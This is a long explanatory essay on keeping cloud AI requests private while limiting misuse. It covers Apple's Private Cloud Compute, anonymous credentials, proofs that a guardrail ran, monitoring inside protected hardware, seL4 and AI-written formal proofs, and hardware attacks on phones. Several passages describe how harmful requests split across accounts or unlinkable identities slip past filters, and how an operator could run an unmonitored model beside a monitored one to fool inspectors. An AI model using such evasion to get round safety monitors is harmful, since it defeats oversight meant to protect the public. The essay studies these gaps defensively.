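Take the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the phone picks m = 5 and r = 2. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends Apple the remainder, 7. Apple computes 7^7, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 33, and the phone halves this to get 14. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, the service computes 14³, finds that the remainder is 5, and accepts the credential. Apple's records from the signing contain only 7 and 28. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and the phone hashes and pads the number before disguising it.

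The phone sends its request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, then sends the phone a short list of servers that are likely to be free. The load balancer receives no information that identifies the user, so it can't steer a particular person's request to a server that an attacker controls.

The next step is server attestation, in which a server sends a device a signed statement proving what software it runs. This reverses device attestation, since the phone does the checking. Apple issues each PCC server a certificate after photographing the server's components at high resolution and rechecking the server at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server presents this certificate and a signed measurement of its software. The phone looks for the measurement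 in a public log that Apple can add entries to but can't remove them from undetected. The phone must find a match before it encrypts the request's key for this server to open.

Inside the server, a Secure Enclave like the one in an iPhone holds the decryption key, and the rest of the system can't copy it. The server runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data. In case the deletion misses something, Apple has the server periodically discard the memory areas that handled requests and pick new random encryption keys for its disk at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. The server has no remote command line and no general-purpose logging, so staff receive only a fixed set of measurements about how it is running.

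Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner, so researchers may have to wait weeks to examine a version that is already handling requests. Even then, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out, attestation and the log establish which program is running but not how well it protects privacy. The same applies to the settings and models that the program loads. When a phone finds a matching entry, the match is evidence that researchers can examine this version, but not that anyone has examined it or found it sound.

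### The 2024 critique and the move to Google Cloud

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design in the week of the announcement, before Apple had released any code. Its *PCC* (2024) called the conventional security excellent but expressed more doubt about the parts specific to AI. Apple owns the keys behind the attestations, so they give only limited assurance to a customer who distrusts Apple. Apple had used Swift, which prevents many memory errors, for the software that manages requests, but the code on its graphics processors (GPUs) was probably in Metal, which does not prevent them. Some Apple GPUs, unlike Nvidia's, had a flaw called LeftoverLocals that let one program read another's AI output on the same machine. Trail of Bits thought PCC might reduce this danger, because an attacker would struggle to get onto the same server as a chosen victim.

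The reviewers also wanted to know what the permitted logs contained and whether Apple would ever train models on PCC. Trained models retain traces of their training data, so training on users' requests would contradict the promise to keep nothing.

Apple has since answered some of this by publishing production software images and a research environment that runs PCC software on a Mac, so researchers no longer have to rely on Apple's description. In June 2026 it extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that combine Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the physical machine's operator. Nvidia identifies the GPUs as its Blackwell generation, which can protect data while processing it.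 Titan checks that the machine starts properly.

The extension weakens the objection about keys, because no single hardware maker could now forge a complete report. For any component that could leak customers' data if an attacker took it over, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent, verifiable list of all the Google hardware in the system. But Apple alone still decides which software its phones will accept. It also kept its own servers running in parallel (InfoQ, 2026), and the original objection still applies to those.

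This arrangement also depends on more suppliers. Apple counts everything from firmware and the host machine's operating system to the application code as part of the trusted computing base, because it doesn't think hardware isolation alone is enough. That is more candid than trusting only the isolation, but it makes the base very large. To help outsiders check it, Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

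Apple has kept its rule that PCC uses personal data only to fulfil the request, which excludes using it for training. Outsiders now have to study the code to confirm that the software obeys this rule.

Other companies can now build similar services without Apple's chips or phones. Google Cloud offers developers sample code for an app that encrypts its prompts so that only an attested server can read them.

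### What the company controls by keeping the model

The model's parameters, or weights, never reach the device, so an owner who defeats all of its security still has no copy of the model to run. The company can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit how fast each customer sends requests, and cut a customer off. These controls run on the server, so altering the software on the device doesn't disable them. The company can also improve a filter for everyone at once, without waiting for owners to install an update.

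These advantages last only while the weights stay on the server. The model's developer often rents machines from a cloud provider, whose staff might copy the weights. A report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes confidential inference, which runs the model in a trusted execution environment to protect the customer's data, the weights, or both. To protect the weights, the model's owner stores them encrypted and releases the key only to a server that has attested to running approved software. The report cites RAND's recommendation to use such hardware, where available, for models so dangerous that governments might try to steal them. It also recommends protection against physical attacks, because data centre staff can touch the machines.

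A company can keep its model's weights confidential, its customers' requests confidential, or both. Keeping the weights confidential while recording every request is the most convenient combination for limiting misuse.

PCC's anonymity makes it harder to cut off someone who misuses the model. If a filter on a PCC server catches a plainly dangerous request, the server can refuse it, but it has only a single-use credential that Apple can't trace to a phone. Apple could stop issuing credentials to a particular phone, but it doesn't know which phone sent the request, so the owner can use another credential and try again.

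Including the filter in the published software image would also let people who want to avoid it study it on their own computers. A company could keep the filter secret, but then researchers couldn't confirm that it does nothing else with the data.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Suppose a filter scores each request for risk from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Twenty requests that score 0.1 each will all pass. A defence that adds up an account's scores would get a total of 2.0 and could block the account. But a nurse who asks twenty ordinary questions about drug doses would reach the same total, so keeping a history of scores doesn't necessarily make a defence more accurate.

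*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls this kind of protection a stateful defence. The company stores past requests and replies under a stable identifier, such as an account, and blocks the user if evidence of misuse builds up. People can get around it by changing accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) therefore concludes that the stored information has to cover the traffic of all users. It also notes that honest people often send similar requests, so the defence has to decide whether a group of related requests is harmful. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the case where the service can't tell which identities belong to the same person, which is true of PCC by design.

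OpenAI's recent investigations give some idea of how useful records are. On October 8, 2026, the company announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fake material. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that they placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets.

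Neither news report explains how OpenAI first noticed the accounts, but the findings indicate what information it had.

| OpenAI's finding | Information it probably needed | On a server like PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operators described their campaigns to superiors | The text of earlier requests and replies | The server deletes it after each reply |
| Seven invented journalists belonged to one Iranian operation | A link between separate requests, such as an account | Single-use credentials remove the link |
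| Both groups connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location | Network addresses | The relay hides the phone's address |
| The invented journalists had published nearly 100 articles | Public websites, and the names to search for | The websites remain, but the company has no stored names |

A filter that examined one request at a time might have stopped the operators from forging leaked documents, but it would have had little reason to stop someone editing an article or a progress report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes even more routine requests from another influence operation, whose members asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, remove links and format data for spreadsheets. Blocking such requests would also block a great deal of office work. They became evidence only when viewed alongside the accounts' other requests.

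OpenAI described an earlier case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). According to CyberScoop, a user asked ChatGPT for help with an operation concerning Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Weeks later, the same user's prompts indicated that the operation had gone ahead anyway. A model on a server that stored nothing would still have refused the original request, but OpenAI couldn't have connected the later prompts with the refusal or noticed that the refusal hadn't stopped the operation.

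Records also have limits. The Iranian operation's first article appeared in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced the bans. If the operators were using ChatGPT from the beginning, OpenAI's records didn't lead to a quick ban. OpenAI also can't report the cases it misses, so its reports can't be used to work out what share of such campaigns it catches. The reports do show that stored conversations can expose operations that no single request would give away. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught," which it probably wouldn't have done if the server had stored nothing.

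PCC was designed to protect customers' data, not to limit misuse. At a conference in June 2026, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented four levels of security for customers' data in cloud AI. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that level 0 relies on company policy, level 1 adds isolated and auditable servers, level 2 adds public transparency and anonymous access, and level 3 adds defences against sophisticated hardware attacks. Because level 2 makes access anonymous, a service that moves up from level 1 loses the account link that OpenAI probably used.

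### Proving that a filter ran

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep requests private and still limit misuse. The least ambitious is to prove that every request went through a filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Their system is for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search. A guardrail is a filter on what an agent receives, does and replies. Users have no way to tell whether a developer actually runs the guardrail it advertises, and developers don't want to publish their agents' code.

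The solution is a public program, f, that contains the guardrail, g. A trusted execution environment loads f and records its hash, m. Only then does f load the developer's private agent, A, whose inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through the guardrail. For a user's request x, the guarded agent produces a reply

r = g(x, A).

The hardware then signs a statement containing m and the hash H(x, r). The user calculates the expected m from the public source code, hashes the request and reply, and checks both values and the signature. If everything matches, the guardrail program built from that code handled that reply. The agent stays private because the hardware never measures it.

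Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. The protected version took 25% to 38% longer to run the guardrails and produce replies. In one test, the average time for a reply rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking took 5 milliseconds. Cost was a bigger drawback than speed. The protected machine was $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the price of an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the whole system had to fit in memory.

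The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and the guardrails made many mistakes. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3, a filter for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to fool it, or exploit a flaw in f to bypass it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, and recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested.

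The experiment also left some of the system outside the protected hardware. Llama Guard, the filter model, ran on an outside company's service, so the proof covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. In the chat version, the signed statement included the reply but not the user's request.

The main difficulty for an AI-access device is that the system protects an honest user from a dishonest developer, while an owner who wants harmful help would prefer that no guardrail ran. The proof would be more useful to a regulator, or to a company that licenses its model to a device maker and wants evidence that the maker filters every request. They could get that evidence without reading anyone's conversations. The proof still wouldn't help with a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests, unless the guardrail had access to earlier requests.

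### Counting requests without identifying people

The company can also use blind signatures to limit how many requests each device sends. It gives every genuine device at most k credentials a day, and the server stores the serial number of each credential it accepts so that it can reject any that are reused. Someone with N devices can then send at most N × k requests a day, and the server still can't link requests from the same person. The stored serial numbers contain nothing about what anyone asked.

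This would work well against the relay described earlier, in which one genuine phone serves many hidden customers. If k is 200, the customers share 200 requests a day, and the operator has to buy more phones to grow. The devices should fetch their credentials in batches well before using them. Otherwise, the company could guess who sent a request by comparing the times when credentials were fetched and used.

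The limit has to be high enough for honest people who use the model heavily, so it can't stop a patient person whose project needs forty questions. It also wouldn't affect influence operators who polish a few articles a week. The company can't use the credentials to ban someone after a harmful request, for the same reason that Apple can't.

### A memory inside protected hardware

Gloria Z (2026) goes further in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She suggests running misuse classifiers on every request, inside the same trusted execution environment as the model. If a classifier raised an alarm, the software would send the material to another protected AI system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules. The server could also require proof of age from an independent identity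 checker without learning who the customer is. Outsiders would check the software that handles the data without anyone needing to read the data itself.

The server could let a classifier of this kind use past conversations by storing each customer's history in encrypted form, with a key available only to attested classifier software, and deleting it after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Staff couldn't read the history, but the classifier could detect a harmful request split across several conversations. This would break PCC's first requirement, which forbids keeping personal data in any form after the reply. It would also require a lasting identifier for each customer, which would reduce the anonymity that stops attackers from singling people out. Whether customers would accept this probably depends on how much they trust the hardware, because a successful attack would expose a month of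 conversations instead of the few requests in progress.

Gloria Z acknowledges that researchers have found many ways to extract secrets from trusted execution environments, and that anyone who obtains a chip maker's signing keys can forge attestations. Measurements can also be incomplete. If a setting that turns off the classifier isn't part of the measured software, the attestation looks the same whether the classifier is on or off. Gloria Z cites Trail of Bits, which stressed this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service.

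The post also describes how a data centre's operator could run a monitored model for the inspectors and an unmonitored one beside it. That would defeat a treaty between governments that distrust each other, which is the post's main concern, but it matters less here. The owner of a phone can't start programs in the company's data centre, so for this purpose the operator and the inspectors are mostly on the same side.

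Deciding what to do after an alarm is harder. The protected system could refuse further requests or suspend the customer's identifier without telling anyone why. If its false alarms were as common as Llama Guard's, it would suspend many innocent people, who could appeal to a human only if they agreed to reveal their conversations. OpenAI's investigators also did things that a sealed classifier can't easily do, such as tracing invented journalists to real publications. To allow that kind of work, the software would need a rule for releasing some conversations to people. The rule would be part of the public code, so customers could read in advance what would expose them, but it would also show anyone planning misuse how to stay just below the threshold.

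## Mathematical proof: what verified software guarantees

Secure boot, attestation and a protected server all run on code that may contain mistakes. Testing finds mistakes by running the code on sample inputs, but a function that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, too many to test. A formal proof covers every input, but it shows only that the code meets its specification under certain assumptions. Both the specification and the assumptions can have gaps that matter when the device's owner may be the attacker.

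### From specification to binary

Engineers describe a program at several levels of detail. The model, one level below the specification, describes in mathematical terms how the program does its job. Programmers write the source code, often in C, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the instructions the processor runs. A proof about the model alone does not rule out mistakes in the code, so the most thorough proofs connect all the levels.

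The connection between two levels is refinement. A program refines a specification if it never does anything the specification forbids. If B(X) stands for the set of all behaviours that X allows, a complete chain of proofs establishes

B(binary) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ B(model) ⊆ B(specification),

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". Any rule that every behaviour in the specification obeys is then a rule that the binary obeys too, so engineers can study the short specification instead of the long binary.

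To prove one link, researchers define which states of the program correspond to which states of the specification. They show that the program and specification start in corresponding states, and that for every step the program takes, the specification permits a step that keeps their states in correspondence. By induction, the states correspond however long the program runs. A proof assistant, software that checks each line of reasoning against the rules of logic, confirms that the proof covers every case.

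Suppose a chip stores eight public settings, numbered 0 to 7, and the device's secret attestation key sits directly after them in memory. Apps may ask for setting i.

| Level | Description of the read function |
|---|---|
| Specification | Return setting i if i is from 0 to 7, otherwise an error |
| Model | Test whether i is in range, then either look it up in a list of eight values or report an error |
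| Source code | `if (i < 0) return ERROR; if (i > 7) return ERROR; return slot[i];` |
| Binary | Compare i with 0 and 7, jump to the error code if it is outside, otherwise load the four bytes that begin at start + 4i |

The proof has two cases. If i is out of range, every level gives an error. If i is in range, 4i is at most 28, so the processor loads nothing beyond byte 31 and cannot reach the key, which begins at byte 32. If the programmer had typed `i > 8`, asking for setting 8 would return the first four bytes of the key where the specification requires an error. The proof would fail for that case, but a tester who tried 0 to 7 and then 100 would have missed the mistake.

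Suppose another engineer later uses setting 3 to store the owner's unlock code. Every app can read the code, and the proof still holds, because the specification doesn't restrict which apps can read a setting. The secure boot rule "run a program only if its signature is valid" has a similar gap. It allows old versions with valid signatures, so Android uses a rollback counter to block them.

A specification can also be too loose. A function that always returns an error satisfies "Never read outside the eight slots." If the specification let the function return any number for an invalid slot, code that returned part of the secret key would count as a correct refinement.

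### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is the best-known program with proofs at nearly all of these levels. It is a microkernel, a kernel that does only what requires the processor's full privileges and leaves drivers, file systems and everything else to ordinary programs that it isolates from one another. Its co-creator Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The effort of verification grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, so the designers left out whatever they could.

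*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein, Andronick, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2010) describes the first proof of the seL4 kernel, completed in July 2009. It reports a chain of proof from an abstract specification down to the C code. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. It took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 24 for each of the kernel's 8,500 lines of C. Engineers have since extended the proof to well over a million lines.

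The central result is functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. This rules out buffer overflows, crashes and many other common flaws in the verified code. Further proofs show that the kernel can prevent a program from changing another's data without permission (integrity), learning its secrets (confidentiality) or taking away its resources (availability). For some processors, a separate tool also proves that the binary matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

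Which seL4 proofs are complete depends on the processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists those that the original research group considers complete. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification, has announced newer ones.

| Processor family | Code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
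| 64-bit Arm, used in almost all current phones | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No |

In June 2026 Proofcraft also proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a version of the kernel that guarantees processor time to urgent tasks. Heiser had not expected this proof until 2027. But all these proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core, and phones have several. Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

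The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining assumptions, which matter more for an AI-access device than for the drones and electric cars that already use seL4.

| Assumption | What the proof leaves out | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel | A mistake could undo the isolation |
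| The kernel has started in a correct state | About 1,200 lines of boot code | The proposal relies on start-up checks |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | Processor flaws and physical attacks | The owner has the device and may tamper with it |
| No other chip overwrites the kernel's memory | Components with direct memory access | Phones contain modems, cameras and graphics processors |
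| The model includes every way that information can leak | Timing differences | An app might infer a secret from how long an operation takes |

Heiser writes that if someone can make the hardware misbehave, "all bets are off". Researchers have done this to other chips by briefly disturbing their voltage. A verified kernel could therefore protect an attestation key well from hostile apps but do little against an owner who attacks the chip or the boot code. More work could close the gap in the boot code, since the seL4 team once verified an earlier version of it against a precise specification, but the proof would still depend on nobody tampering with the hardware.

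### Verified compilers, cryptography and attestation

CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the program it produces behaves as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert as one of the first major successes in verifying large software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

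Cryptographic code suits formal verification because mathematicians have already defined what it must compute. HACL*, a verified library that Mozilla uses in Firefox, has proofs that its functions return the right values, stay within their own memory, and don't let secret values decide which instructions run or which addresses they read. The last property removes a common source of timing leaks, although it can't rule out leaks through power consumption.

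VRASED, which Ivan De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues published in 2019, applies proof to device attestation on very simple chips, such as those in sensors. A small circuit monitors the processor and resets it if any code other than the attestation routine tries to read the secret key, or if something interrupts the routine or jumps into the middle of it. The team verified the circuit with an automatic checker, took the cryptographic code from HACL*, and proved that the two together give a sound attestation. The proof does not cover an attacker who physically alters the chip.

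A newer design from some of the same researchers also covers what the device computes after it starts. In *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), the protected hardware certifies that a particular AI model ran to completion on genuine sensor data and produced a particular result. Keeping the bulky model-running code out of the most trusted part of the chip shrinks that part by about 96% compared with earlier designs. *VECODI* considers attackers who hold the device and can copy its unprotected storage, but it assumes that the trusted code has no flaws. It also excludes side channels, fault injection and invasive changes to the hardware, all of which an owner bent on misuse could try.

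### Where the bugs in verified systems were

Researchers have tested whether such proofs hold up in practice. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The early errors in CompCert were in the front end, which had no proof at the time, and in the specification of PowerPC machine code, which left out a limit on the size of certain numbers. After the developers fixed these errors, Csmith tested the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

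In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Through testing and code review they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of the bugs they found were in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as in the routines that pass data to the network or the disk, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

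seL4 has a similar history. The foundation reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but it has found defects in every category of code that the proofs assume to be correct. One flaw that could crash the kernel persisted in an unverified Intel configuration from version 4 to version 13, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three more security flaws. The worst let a malicious program on some Intel machines run its own code with the kernel's full privileges, again in an unverified configuration. The other two were in the handling of the processor's cache and in the saving of registers when the kernel switches between programs. They also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that both operations work correctly. One of these two flaws could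 crash the whole system and was present in every previous version. After that release, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported further problems. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the fixes were in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs.

seL4's own developers compiled most of this record, but Anthropic and the users who reported bugs had no reason to spare the verified code. All three cases support the same conclusion: the proofs removed bugs where they applied, and the bugs that remained were in the surrounding code and the specifications. An unverified kernel is much worse. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws in Linux, the kernel that Android uses, from a single run of an AI system in 2026.

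### Proofs written by AI

Hardly anyone can afford a proof that takes 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. AI systems are now reducing the labor required. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because its tendency to make things up does no harm. A small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

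In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced verification engineer found that Claude Code could do many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025) reports that AI's success rate at proving that human-supplied code meets a human-supplied specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In a harder task, which Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes only the specification, and the AI writes both the code and the proof.

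| Language | Vericoding success rate, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny was designed to pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean usually requires the steps to be written out. This probably explains much of the difference. Tegmark expected the numbers to improve quickly, and his group had begun verifying the messaging app Signal.

Less than a year later, AI had moved from exercises to software in everyday use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the library huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications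 and had Claude prove that no input could cause a failure.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Because the proofs concern the compiled binary, nobody has to trust the compiler. They total about 180 million lines, with an average of 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes.

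"Never crashes" is a weak specification, because a signature checker that accepted every signature would satisfy it. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to its published standard. This proof comes much closer to functional correctness, and it was possible because engineers had agreed on a precise standard decades earlier.

Most software has no written specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a software kit's code into formal language, which led to 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that the exercise didn't show whether the code was correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer sells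 help with those choices, but the results so far support their argument.

### What cheaper proofs would change for a phone

At seL4's original rate, verifying 20 million lines of operating system would take about 26,000 person-years and 470 million lines of proof, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. Claude's 180 million lines suggest that sheer volume is no longer an obstacle. A platform owner could now reasonably aim to prove that the code that reads incoming messages, images and web pages contains no memory errors. This would remove many of the flaws that let a malicious file take over a phone. It would also remove some of the openings that owners use to attack their own phones.

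Updates would also be easier to verify. A proof applies to one version of a program, and Android phones receive new versions every month. If an AI can repair the proof overnight, the platform owner could have its signing system reject any build that lacks a valid one. The phone would still only need to check a signature, and the proof requirement would stop the platform owner from mistakenly signing code with certain kinds of flaw.

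Isolating a phone's critical functions in small verified programs would be a better way to get stronger guarantees than verifying all of its software. Heiser describes LionsOS, a system built on seL4 from small, separate programs, most of them under 500 lines. Its driver for one network chip has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size. Where a new driver would be too much work, LionsOS runs the Linux driver in a virtual machine, which prevents it from interfering with the rest of the system. A phone could likewise run Android in a virtual machine and keep the keys, the attestation code and the connection to the AI service in small verified programs outside it.

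This still relies on hardware that stops the modem, camera and graphics chips from writing to memory not assigned to them. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration yet covers that hardware or the kernel's start-up. Modem firmware is usually secret, so outsiders can't verify it. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns that every component can behave as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

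### The dispute over provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to hardware. They reason that a sufficiently capable attacker, human or AI, will find any weakness that exists, so defenders should rely only on mathematical proof and the laws of physics, which no attacker can get around. Their provably compliant hardware would refuse to run programs that lack a proof, and could also have a proven location limit, expiry date or remote off switch. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the secret keys before anyone could read them.

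Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raised five objections:

- Proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. NASA's engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.
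- The most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body.
- Even with a good model, nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions.
- AI would help with the proofs but not soon enough with the modelling, which is harder.
- Nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one that the proof describes.

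In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, described gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He thinks large AI models are far too big for today's verification tools. He also thinks that adding a world model to the proof only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

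Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He argued that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He also argued that physicists already have complete formal laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and safety rules. He thought that simple limits would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that AI would soon make the proofs easy to produce. A commenter on Dickson's post added that some of the proposals were narrower than Dickson suggested. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body.

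The two sides disagree less about phones than about DNA. Omohundro was right that proofs would become easy to produce, at least for software, and Dickson had conceded that AI would probably help there. The objection about data on starting conditions hardly applies to a digital device that starts from a known state. Attestation partly answers the objection about identifying the machine, because it can show which software is running. But it can't show that the factory built the chip exactly as designed, or that nobody has altered it since.

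Omohundro's appeal to physics is less convincing. Engineers predict a phone's behaviour using a model in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1, because no computer could derive that behaviour from the fundamental laws. The model is accurate only while the voltage, temperature and timing stay within the chip's limits, and a physical attacker pushes the chip outside them. Tamper sensors would help, but a proof that they erase the keys in time would have to assume a list of ways to tamper, and an attacker might find one that isn't on it.

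### "Cannot be misused" and "sends requests only through this channel"

A specification for a device divides its possible histories, meaning everything it receives, computes and sends, into allowed and forbidden ones. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner each ask what dose of a drug would be dangerous for an adult weighing 60 kilograms. They use the same words on identical devices, so the two histories are the same. Any specification must allow both or forbid both, even though only the poisoner's request is misuse. The requirement that a device cannot be misused therefore can't be written as a rule about its behaviour alone. More context, such as the account's earlier requests, would separate some of these pairs, but not those in which the poisoner has carefully imitated a nurse.

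Engineers can specify a substitute for harm. For example, they could prove that the device never shows a reply unless a filter has scored the request below 0.5 for risk. This rule is precise, and Jin and colleagues' proof that a guardrail ran is close to it. But the rule defines harm by the filter's score, and experiments are needed to test how well that score matches real harm. In one such experiment, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe examples.

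A rule about where requests go needs no judgement about anyone's intentions. It could read:

for every history h and every packet p that leaves the device in h, sender(p) = gateway and destination(p) = approved server.

The gateway is a small program that handles all communication with the AI company. If the system starts with the right permissions, the isolation proofs of a kernel like seL4 guarantee that only the network driver can control the radio and only the gateway can pass data to the driver. Engineers would then need to prove that the gateway's own code sends data only to the approved server, which is manageable for a program of a few hundred lines.

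An altered client on such a device couldn't bypass a filter in the gateway or contact a different AI service. The rule would suit a dedicated assistant much better than a phone, whose owner expects to browse the web and send messages. Even for an assistant, the specification would have to cover every way data could leave the device, including Bluetooth, USB ports and any maintenance connection. The modem is a separate computer with its own software, so the specification would have to treat it as either part of the proof or a possible attacker.

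## Laboratory attacks on phones, consoles and secure processors

A proof about a gateway program assumes that the chip starts the right code and executes every instruction correctly. Device owners with suitable equipment can attack both assumptions, and security researchers have done so on phones, games consoles and servers.

A laboratory attack shows that someone with a stated kind of access and stated tools can break a device, but not how many owners will. That depends on how many people want what the break gives them and how hard it is to repeat. A researcher may spend years finding a flaw, but other owners may be able to exploit it in an afternoon if the result is a program that anyone can download.

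### A flaw in the first code an iPhone runs

On June 18, 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, with working code. The firm's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the attack to a combination of two faults. The first is in a USB controller designed by Synopsys, which writes incoming data straight into the chip's memory. Certain malformed messages make the controller write to the wrong place. The second fault is in how Apple set up the chip. A separate unit can restrict which parts of memory the controller reaches, but the boot ROM leaves this unit in a mode that lets everything through. Data from the cable can therefore overwrite the boot ROM's working memory, which lets an attacker take control of the processor.

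seL4's proofs assume that no other component overwrites the kernel's memory, and the USB controller violated the same assumption here. A proof of the boot ROM's code would have prevented the attack only if the specification had required the restricting unit to be switched on.

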